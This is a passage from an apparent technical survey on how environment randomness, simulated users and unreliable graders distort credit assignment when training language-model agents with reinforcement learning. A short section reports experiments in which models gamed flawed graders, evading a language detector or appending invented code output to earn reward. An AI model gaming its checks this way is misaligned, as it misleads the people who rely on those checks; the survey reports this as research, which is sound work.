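Blocking can also make rollouts affect one another. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from the same address, so on one benchmark it ran at most one attempt per site at a time and waited two minutes between attempts. If group-relative training sends eight rollouts of the same task to the same site at once, requests from an early rollout may trigger a CAPTCHA that a later one has to face.

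### Simulated users

In the τ-bench family of benchmarks for customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer from written instructions and may reply differently to the same message in different conversations. Much of this variation is harmless, but the simulated customer also makes mistakes. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) found that it typically departs from its instructions late in a conversation, when several follow-up requests compete with the original one. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tested agents on databases of medical records and classified the errors that forced its researchers to rerun a simulation. The simulated user left out a required detail in 41.8% of these cases and ended the conversation too early in 19.5%.

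These errors can also help the agent, so a trainer who looked only at failures would miss some of them. *SEATauBench* (2026) has a separate category for errors that made a task too easy, for instance because the user supplied information that it should have withheld.

Estimates of how often simulated users spoil a conversation vary, partly because some are shares of all conversations and others are shares of failed ones. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) had two annotators with customer service experience check 194 conversations, and they found only 4 in which the user's behaviour could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined only failed conversations, 45 with simulated users and 45 with human users. It attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent, compared with 24.5% of those with human users.

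The choice of user simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) used a language model, with a researcher auditing its labels, to find the main cause of each failure on τ²-Bench. When people played the customer, the agent succeeded in 61% of conversations, or 75% after removing failures that came from the user or the environment, which implies that nearly half of the failures weren't the agent's fault. When a simulator called UserLM played the customer, the corresponding figures were 22% and 70%. An agent of roughly the same ability therefore succeeded almost three times as often with people as with UserLM.

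In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that user simulators cause trouble when they can steer the conversation and decide when the task is finished. They instead give the simulated user a list of questions it can answer. The simulated user answers these in natural language and deflects anything else the agent asks. Its wording can still vary somewhat, but it has much less room to change the task.

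### The servers that run the model

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next token. Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how a server groups requests into batches, and therefore on what other customers are asking. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

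*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 on a task that involved adding a method to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

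This kind of noise changes which token the agent produces, so it is best counted with the agent's own sampling. A request that fails altogether is best counted with the environment's randomness. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the same open models through several providers and scored a question as wrong if errors persisted after up to three retries. Some providers hit rate limits and others returned empty or truncated responses, which lowered the models' scores. Similar failures occur during training on the developer's own servers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that 56% of the software failures recorded during reinforcement learning came from the engines that generate the model's text and 36% from sandboxes and tool calls.

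### Running the agent again

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of run-to-run variation discussed here. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software projects. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation, and in the other harness it raised the standard deviation of that model's scores from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

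A few points may not sound like much, but averaging over 500 tasks hides most of the variation, and training compares rollouts of the same task. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so the other 37.4% had mixed results. We can work out from this how often two attempts would disagree. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, then

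$$P(\text{two attempts disagree})=2p(1-p),$$

$$P(\text{five attempts are mixed})=5p(1-p)\,[1-p(1-p)].$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, the first probability is always between 40% and 53% of the second. Two attempts would therefore give different results on about 15–20% of tasks.

*ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, tested GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% in both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run, with equal numbers of new passes and new failures.

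Another way to express this variation is the intraclass correlation. It is the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The ICC is 1 if the agent solves some tasks on every attempt and fails the rest on every attempt, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate and outcomes vary only from attempt to attempt. For DeepSWE-preview, the figures above imply an ICC of roughly 0.56 to 0.67.

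In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC of agents that search the web, using 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On the hardest level, GPT-5 was far more accurate than GPT-4o, but its results on a given question varied more. The variance within a question, calculated from the paper's figures, works out at about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 still had the higher ICC on that level, at 0.629, because GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly and so its results varied little from question to question. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as a large gain in consistency as well as accuracy, which these variances don't support.

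In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistic to different set-ups of an agent. They gave agents four scientific tasks, varied the model, the time limit, the instructions and two other settings, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The researchers then pooled scores from three of the tasks, counting only completed runs that made a genuine attempt. Differences between set-ups explained 46.1% of the variance in these scores, and the remaining 53.9% was variation between runs of the same set-up.

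None of these figures measures the share of variation due to luck, because the studies don't isolate the part caused by the environment schedule. Mustahsan and colleagues, for instance, marked an answer wrong if a query took more than 120 seconds or hit an unrecoverable error, so their within-question variance includes service failures as well as changes in the agent's reasoning.

### Grading the same work again

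We can isolate outcome noise by keeping the agent's finished work and repeating only the grading. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses test results to decide which versions to develop further. They reran the tests on the patches (the code changes the agents had submitted) from 1,929 archived evaluations, testing each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one.

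With four processors, the verdict differed across the three runs in only two of the 1,929 cases, both on the same task. Cutting the processing power to a sixteenth changed the majority verdict only in those two cases.

| Study | What ran again | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ComponentBench | Agent, environment and grading | 17.3% of tasks |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Agent, environment and grading | About 15–20% of tasks |
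| Ding and colleagues | Grading only | 0.1% of evaluations |

The results are compatible because a patch depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. When the agent starts again, it may read a different file, get a different response from a tool and write a different patch, which may then get a different test result. When the same patch is graded again, only the grading can vary, and here it hardly did.

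Still, 0.1% is probably too low for graders in general. Ding and colleagues ran everything offline, which removes one common cause of flaky tests. The evaluations covered 200 tasks from only three software repositories, so one or two more flaky tasks could have changed the figure considerably. In a separate experiment with another benchmark, a reference solution failed one of three identical runs because of an intermittent crash. Graders that rely on a language model's judgement may vary more than unit tests do.

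The remaining variation, which is most of it, comes from the agent's sampling and from transition noise, and we can't find out how much comes from each by rerunning the agent. An agent whose only tool fails 15% of the time, and which never retries, succeeds in 85% of attempts. So does an agent that has a perfect tool but chooses a wrong action 15% of the time. Their results look the same however often we run them, but the luck share is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

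*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, removes one source of randomness by restoring the software to the same state before every run. One model's scores on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679, so the agent's own variation can be enough to cause large differences in score, though a slow page or dropped connection during a run could also contribute. Coding agents in isolated sandboxes probably face little randomness from the environment too, since most of their commands give the same output every time. Transition noise should matter more for agents that deal with live websites or simulated users. Sakib's luck shares of 0.33 to 0.53 came from a simulated office, so we can't tell from them how large the share is on the live web.

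### Chance and fixed error

In all the cases so far, the same actions could have earned a different reward on another attempt. A test that always rejects a particular correct solution is a different problem. The expected reward for that solution is 0 both before and after grading, so nature's advantage at that step is 0 and the decomposition shows no bad luck. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because the result is always the same.

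SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, shows that a benchmark can be screened for inconsistent test results and still contain many broken tasks. Its creators ran the tests on each reference solution several times and dropped any task whose tests didn't pass consistently (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). People also checked whether the tests were relevant and not too broad. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

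The audit began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some defects.

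OpenAI describes four main defects. Some tests require details that are not in the instructions. Some instructions leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and other instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. An agent can therefore pass some broken tasks. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

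Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions didn't say so. On five tasks, the agents' pass rate rose from at most 15% before the repairs to more than 50% afterwards. Someone who saw only the original scores would have concluded that the agents were reliably bad at these tasks.

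Ding and colleagues' replay had both problems. Besides the two unstable verdicts, 23 verdicts differed from the archive in all six reruns. Seven differed because someone had since revised the list of required tests, and nine because the tests needed a web page that the isolated sandbox couldn't reach. An offline grader can likewise reject a correct patch every time because it lacks a package that the patch needs. The other seven differences, all from one task, remain unexplained and disappeared on a second machine. With newer builds of the sandbox images, 16 majority verdicts changed. Six matching reruns on one machine therefore showed that a verdict was stable there, but not whether it was correct or would hold elsewhere.

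Whether an error counts as chance or as fixed can also depend on which rollouts we compare. Buchanan and colleagues found that 43% of the defective Terminal-Bench tasks had drifted, meaning that a package, website or other outside resource had changed after the benchmark's release. If a website changed last month, every rollout in today's GRPO group gets the same new page, so the change can't explain why one rollout succeeded and another failed. But a CAPTCHA that the site shows to only one of the group's eight rollouts can explain why that rollout failed when others succeeded.

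## How chance outcomes misdirect credit

Suppose every tool call has a 2% chance of failing, whatever the agent does. A rollout with $n$ calls then has at least one failure with probability $1-0.98^n$, which is 0.18 for 10 calls and 0.64 for 50. For 314 calls, the average for the agent that Cui and colleagues trained, it is 0.998. When eight rollouts with 50 calls each are compared as a group, there is a 97% chance that some had a failure and others didn't.

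Many of these failures do no harm, because the agent can retry. But even if only one failure in ten ruins the rollout, failures over 50 calls will ruin about 9.5% ($1-0.998^{50}$) of the rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded. A grader that rejects one correct solution in ten does about the same damage. The grader is easier to analyse because its mistakes come after the agent's last action.

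### Eight correct rollouts

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group solve the task, but the grader wrongly fails each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It passes all eight in about 43% of such groups (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43) and almost never fails all eight. In the other 57%, some rollouts get a reward of 1 and others get 0, although all of them should have got 1.

| Rollouts wrongly failed | Probability | Advantage of each failed rollout | Advantage of each other rollout |
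|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | none failed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −2.47 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −1.62 | +0.54 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −1.21 | +0.72 |

With one false failure in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.875. The failed rollout is 0.875 below the mean and the others are 0.125 above it. Dividing by the sample standard deviation of 0.354 gives −2.47 and +0.35. Every action in the failed rollout gets −2.47, so training makes a whole series of good decisions less likely. This penalty is also much larger than the −0.94 that each failure gets in a group with four real successes and four real failures.

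Sakib counted these false differences while training a 2-billion-parameter model in the simulated back office, using a grader that rejected 10% of correct results. Across three training runs, all eight rollouts were correct in 3,726 of 7,200 groups, and 2,080 of those 3,726 (55.8%) showed a false difference. The formula predicts 57.0%. The false differences disappear if the rollouts in a group share one environment schedule, because the grader then wrongly fails all of them or none.

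As an agent improves, grading errors cause a larger share of the reward differences it learns from. If an agent solves a task 99% of the time and is trained on groups of eight rollouts, a reliable grader would give mixed rewards in only 8% of groups. With a grader that fails 10% of correct rollouts, 60% of groups have mixed rewards, and in 87% of those all eight rollouts were correct. Discarding groups with equal rewards, as Cui and colleagues do, doesn't help, because it keeps every group with mixed rewards, including those where the differences come only from grading errors.

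### What averages out

Each of the eight correct rollouts is equally likely to be the one the grader wrongly fails. Over many such groups, the −2.47 and the +0.35s cancel, so these groups add variance to the gradient but no bias.

In groups that also contain real failures, the grader gives a correct rollout 0.9 on average and an incorrect one 0, which is 0.9 times the true reward in both cases. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected gradient has the same direction as it would with a reliable grader and is 0.9 times as large.

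The grader may also pass incorrect work. Let $\delta_{FN}$ be the probability that it fails a correct rollout and $\delta_{FP}$ the probability that it passes an incorrect one. If $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ the observed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid\text{rollout}]=\delta_{FP}+J\,R,\qquad J=1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}.$$

The constant $\delta_{FP}$ does not affect the expected gradient, for the same reason that a baseline does not. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that only the factor $J$ remains.

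Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this, because noise changes the standard deviation too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the gradient for a task then shrinks to $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ times its noise-free size, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. This factor depends on how often the agent solves the task. The values below assume 10% false failures and no false passes.

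| True success rate | Gradient kept without normalization | Gradient kept with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Normalization gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always passes, because their standard deviation is close to zero. False failures keep the standard deviation well above zero and so remove much of this extra weight. This isn't obviously harmful, but it changes the balance between easy and hard tasks in the expected update, and running more rollouts won't average it away.

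Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also model an unreliable grader with separate rates for false failures and false passes. They derive two corrections. One rescales the rewards so that they are right on average, and the other reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the false-failure rate. With 10% false failures, the first correction raises the reward for a pass from 1 to 1/0.9 = 1.11 and leaves a fail at 0. This restores the expected gradient to its full size, but it can't identify which rollouts were wrongly failed, so they still get 0. The gap between them and equally good rollouts that passed widens, and the variance of the rewards rises by 23%.

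In normalized GRPO, rescaling the rewards has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. They report gains from this, but their results also show how much training runs vary. Rescaling alone should give the same updates as no correction, and in one comparison the two gave similar accuracies, 75.4% and 75.7%. In another, they gave 72.8% and 76.5%. El Mansouri and colleagues treat this larger gap as evidence that rescaling alone does harm. By their own argument, the gap is more likely to be chance variation between runs, and it is as large as many of the gains they report.

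### Whether noise only slows learning

If noise merely shrinks the gradient, longer training should make up for it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Rate or Fate?* with a simplified model of GRPO, in which $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate, and

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero however noisy the grader is. If $J$ is negative, meaning the grader passes wrong answers more often than right ones, $p$ rises towards 1. When a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative, as predicted.

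The slowdown can still be large near the end of training. In this model, $p$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect grader, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if there are any false failures. With false failures, the trainer has to double the total length of training to halve the remaining errors, instead of extending it by about 41%.

Other experiments found lasting losses in accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without normalization. It reached 74.3% accuracy with correct rewards, 69.4% with 10% false passes and 20% false failures, and 48.4% with 40% false passes and 50% false failures. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* used the same problems and tried more rollouts per problem, but the gap in accuracy remained even with substantially more computation.

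*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time and penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Noise weakens the gradient but not this penalty, so the model settles closer to its original behaviour, and training it for longer may not help. Sakib used no such penalty. After 100 updates with 10% false failures, Sakib's agents solved 88.0% of the test tasks when graded correctly, compared with 89.9% for agents trained without noise. There were only three runs with noise and two without, so we can't tell whether the difference is real. But false differences in 29% of training groups evidently did little damage to the final agents in this environment.

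### Why long rollouts suffer more

In a longer rollout, more chance events can change the reward. There are also more actions that receive the resulting advantage, including many that had no effect on the outcome. For example, once a coding agent has decided to look at the failing tests, its chance of success hardly depends on whether it runs the whole test suite, runs one test or reads a saved log. If the grader then wrongly fails the rollout, this harmless choice receives an advantage of −2.47, as does every other action in the rollout.

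Pernot and Retault (2026) analyse these actions in *Drowning in Routine*. They call a turn routine if the distribution of the final reward is the same whichever action the policy might take there, and critical otherwise. The decision density $\rho$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. An agent that faces 10 critical turns out of 200 has a density of 0.05.

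On a routine turn, the advantage is unrelated to the choice of action. The product of the advantage and the action's score therefore averages to zero, by the same argument as for a baseline, but it is usually not zero in any particular rollout. Adding routine turns while keeping the critical turns the same leaves the expected gradient unchanged but increases the variance of the gradient estimate in proportion to the number of turns. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the expected gradient divided by the estimate's standard deviation, then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of turns.

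The alternative is to give each turn its own advantage, using a critic (a second network like the one in PPO). A perfect critic would give every routine turn an advantage of exactly zero, so adding routine turns would add no noise. Comparing the two methods gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{rollout}}}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

If critical decisions become four times as rare, the relative benefit of turn-level credit doubles. The harm from using one advantage for the whole rollout therefore depends on how rare those decisions are and not only on the rollout's length. If nearly every turn in a long rollout matters, a critic may not be worth the extra compute.

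The result depends on several assumptions besides a perfect critic. The critical part of the task has to stay equally hard as routine turns are added, and the agent has to keep varying its routine actions. If it almost always takes the same action on a routine turn, as often happens late in training, that turn's score is close to zero and adds little noise. The rollouts in a group must also earn different rewards often enough. In practice, turns are rarely exactly routine and critics make errors, so Pernot and Retault treat the inverse-square-root law as an upper limit on the gain from turn-level credit.

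The law was tested in Diluted Doors, an artificial environment in which the agent repeatedly has to choose the one correct door. Between these choices it passes through routine states, where its actions don't affect the outcome. Changing the number of routine states sets the density of critical turns exactly. Before training, turn-level credit had 2.30 times the signal-to-noise ratio of rollout-level credit when every turn was critical, and 17.41 times when only one in 51 was. The fitted exponent relating this advantage to density was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

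The effect on learning was much smaller. At the lowest density, rollout-level credit needed about 2.1 times as many updates as turn-level credit to reach an average reward of 0.9, and at the highest density the two methods needed about the same number. The factor of 2.1 doesn't count the extra rollouts that the turn-level method ran from each visited state to estimate its values. Pernot and Retault didn't test language-model agents, and nobody has measured the decision density of real ones.

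Diluted Doors has no environment randomness, so the noise on a routine turn comes entirely from the agent's choices on other turns. Luck, such as random grader mistakes, adds to this noise. When every attempt in a group is correct and the grader is reliable, every advantage is zero, so even 300 routine turns add no variance. Once the grader makes mistakes, each of those turns adds some variance, even though the attempts are all correct and there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

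### Noise that depends on behaviour

The averaging argument holds only if chance affects all correct rollouts equally. Often it doesn't, because some ways of working expose the agent to more faults than others. Suppose a coding agent that submits a repair immediately is correct 80% of the time. If it instead runs the tests ten times while improving the repair, it is correct 90% of the time, but each test run has a 2% chance of hanging the sandbox and ending the rollout with a reward of 0.

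| | Repair correct | No hang | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits at once | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Runs the tests ten times | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Training will discourage testing here, which is correct for the measured reward. Testing raises the expected reward only if each run hangs less than about 1.2% of the time. More rollouts would give stronger evidence that testing lowers the reward, and removing luck wouldn't change that result. If the agent tests half the time, the decision to test has an advantage of −0.03, which counts as skill, like the choice of the unreliable refund tool. The lesson is useful if the sandbox also hangs when people use the agent, but if the hangs occur only in training, the agent learns to skip checks that would have improved its work.

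No experiment seems to have directly tested whether flaky tests or unreliable sandboxes teach agents to check less. The closest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with graders that made systematic mistakes. One grader rejected correct answers that used a common formula markup. The models stopped using that markup and then learned the arithmetic, reaching about the same accuracy as with a reliable grader.

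Another grader rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the detector. In both experiments, the models learned to avoid the behaviour that caused correct answers to be marked wrong. They lost little by avoiding it, because neither the markup nor the language affected whether they got the sum right. An agent that stops checking its work would lose something useful, so its accuracy may not recover as theirs did.

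Cai and colleagues' example of a false failure is also a systematic error. A checker may reject the correct answer 12/36 because its answer key says 1/3. It would do so every time, so a model could learn to reduce its fractions. Treating the rejection as a random error would miss this.

Passing wrong answers can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues also used graders that passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly, but accuracy levelled off below its usual value. When it was "python", they learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The graders' overall error rates at the start didn't predict these results. A grader that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the second made fewer mistakes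 at first.

There is evidence that turn and token limits, like flaky tests, can penalize a coding agent for checking its work. In *SWE-Master* (2026), about 20% of rollouts hit these limits, mainly because the agent kept verifying its work or wrote tests so strict that it never submitted. Its developers responded by forcing the agent to submit and adjusting the reward.

Training with faults doesn't always discourage tool use, however. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested agents after a tool had returned a temporary error. An agent trained without faults failed 808 tests. In 380 of those failures (47.0%), it didn't make another call, often telling the user to try again later. An agent trained with various disturbances failed 702 tests and didn't make another call in about 240 of them (34.2%). A retry can fix a temporary error, so training with such errors can reward persistence. In the testing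 example, the hang ends the rollout, so the agent can't retry.

### Finer-grained credit under heavy noise

With a perfect critic, a false failure by the grader would do no harm, because it would count as nature's last move and no action would get the blame. A real critic has to learn its values from the same noisy rewards. Pernot and Retault extend their law to a critic whose errors add noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ per turn to the gradient:

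$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{rollout}}}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma_\epsilon^2}}.$$

When the critic's noise is much larger than the decision density, making decisions rarer no longer increases the benefit of turn-level credit. The formula also assumes the critic's errors cancel on average. If they don't, they can push the update in the wrong direction.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared PPO, which has a critic, with GRPO in *RAGEN*. PPO did better on Sokoban, a puzzle with no randomness, while GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where the agent's moves have random results. They suggest that the randomness made state values hard to estimate. That fits the theory, but PPO also did better on a one-turn gambling task with random rewards. Randomness may be a problem mainly when the critic has to predict its effects over several turns.

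A more distant example is *AEL*, by Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in which an agent manages a portfolio of ten stocks. Giving every component of the agent the same credit for the result worked better than dividing the credit using either counterfactual comparisons or a language model's judgement. Xu and colleagues argue that mistakes in assigning credit built up in a noisy market. The result is only an analogy for training a model's parameters, because the language model itself didn't learn and a separate algorithm chose how the agent retrieved its memories.

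Combining rollout-level and step-level credit may work better than using either alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Its step-level credit compares the later rewards of rollouts that reached the same observation. Rollout-level credit alone gave 85.9% success and step-level credit alone 84.6%, while the best fixed mixture gave 93.1%. A mixture that gave step-level credit more weight when the agent's response was less predictable reached 96.9%. Shuffling these weights among the steps of each rollout lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got them. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the checkpoint that scored best on the same evaluation.

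The paper's analysis also indicates that mixing the rollout-level and step-level estimates should work when their errors are independent. Each estimate should then get a weight inversely proportional to its mean squared error, so even a noisy step-level estimate gets some. But both estimates use the same final rewards, so if the grader wrongly fails a rollout, both fall, and mixing them cannot cancel the error.

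## Repeating runs and replaying single decisions

One noisy result is weak evidence, so collecting more results helps. A trainer can grade the finished work again, run the whole task again, or continue from a saved state in the middle of a rollout. Each method averages out only the randomness that varies from one repeat to the next.

| What the trainer repeats | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost of each repeat |
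|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Outcome noise | Everything the agent and environment did | One run of the tests |
| Whole task | The agent's sampling, transition noise and outcome noise | The task | One full rollout |
| Continuation from a saved state | The same three, but only after the saved point | Everything before the saved point | The rest of the rollout, plus saving and restoring |

### Grading the same work again

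Suppose again that a grader fails 10% of correct solutions. If it grades each solution three times and the majority decides, a correct solution fails only when at least two verdicts are wrong:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

The error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance of a false difference among eight correct rollouts drops from 57% to about 20%. The first two gradings disagree for 18% of correct solutions, and only those need a third, so grading a correct solution takes 2.18 test runs on average.

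This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they all come from a persistent fault, such as a missing package, repeating the run leaves the error rate at 10%. If half of the 10% comes from persistent faults and half from independent ones, a majority vote over three runs still fails 5.8% of correct solutions.

Regrading only the failures and accepting any later pass saves money, and it works well if the grader never passes incorrect work. But suppose the grader also passes 5% of incorrect solutions at random. An incorrect solution then gets up to three chances to pass. The last column below assumes that 10% of the submitted solutions are correct, as on a hard task.

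| Rule | Correct work that fails | Incorrect work that passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade once | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Regrade failures, up to three gradings | 0.1% | 14.3% | 56% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6% |

Regrading failures nearly eliminates false failures but almost triples false passes. The factor $J$, which determines how much of the gradient remains despite the noise, rises only from 0.85 to 0.86. A majority vote raises it to 0.96.

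Incorrect work can plausibly pass at random, because the unreliable part may be the agent's own code. A repair with a timing bug might pass the tests one time in three. A grader that reruns the tests until they pass will usually accept this repair, and training will then reinforce the faulty code.

Regrading takes few resources, but it can't remove noise that arose before grading. A majority vote across repeated gradings would have changed almost nothing in Ding and colleagues' archive, where only 0.1% of verdicts varied.

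### Running the whole task again

Repeating the whole task averages over every source of chance, and the average reward converges on the policy's success rate for that task. The convergence is slow. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

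Telling 60% from 50% takes about 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 runs each. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 90 runs each, and telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

The same arithmetic applies to comparing two actions at a single turn, with each run continuing from that turn. Cui and colleagues' early training rollouts averaged 241 turns. Testing one alternative this precisely at every turn of a rollout that long would take about 186,000 continuations, roughly seven times the number of rollouts in their entire training run.

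Training doesn't need this precision at each turn, because it averages over many noisy estimates. The 385 runs are needed only for a reliable claim about one particular decision.

By contrast, Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell different agent set-ups apart. They compared graded scores rather than passes and failures, and some of their set-ups differed greatly. Differences between set-ups account for 46.1% of the variance in single-run scores. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, they account for 5 × 0.461 / (1 + 4 × 0.461), or 81%, of the variance in five-run averages. Even with five runs, the confidence interval for any one set-up's average remained wide.

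### New schedules or more samples per schedule

When a trainer can control the environment schedule, it has to decide how many schedules to try and how often to run the agent under each. Let $\sigma_S^2$ be the part of the reward variance that the schedule explains and $\sigma_R^2$ the rest. With $m$ schedules and $k$ rollouts under each, the variance of the average reward is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mk}.$$

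More rollouts under the same schedules shrink only the second term. In the refund task with an agent that retries half the time, $\sigma_S^2$ is 0.0525 and $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.075. A budget of 100 rollouts gives these standard errors:

| Schedules | Rollouts per schedule | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.077 |

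If a new schedule costs nothing extra, every rollout should have its own. But suppose each new schedule has a set-up cost $c_S$, perhaps because someone has to build and check a new simulated environment, and each rollout costs $c_R$. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_S^2}\cdot\frac{c_S}{c_R}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-L}{L}\cdot\frac{c_S}{c_R}},$$

where $L$ is the luck share. If a new schedule costs as much as five rollouts, the best number for the refund task is about 2.7, so two or three rollouts per schedule. With a luck share of 0.9 it would be below one, and the trainer should move on to a new schedule after every rollout.

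This rule is for estimating an average success rate. Measuring the luck share itself requires at least two rollouts under each of some schedules, because one rollout per schedule gives only the total variance. Sharing a schedule can also make actions easier to compare.

### What a replay has to restore

Rerunning a task shows how often the agent succeeds, but not which decision mattered. To find out, the trainer can repeatedly restore the state at turn $t$, take action $a$, and let the policy finish the task. The average reward estimates $Q(h_t,a)$. If the policy chooses the action each time, the average estimates $V(h_t)$ instead.

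VinePPO, one of the methods covered in Chenchen Zhang's survey of credit assignment, does this for mathematical reasoning by giving the model a partial solution and sampling ways to complete it. Undoing what an agent did to a computer is harder than cutting a transcript short, because the agent's commands may have edited files, installed packages and started programs.

A sandbox has to restore its files and its programs' memory to the same point. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only the files are restored, a running program still has file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the memory makes the program resume work on files that have since changed.

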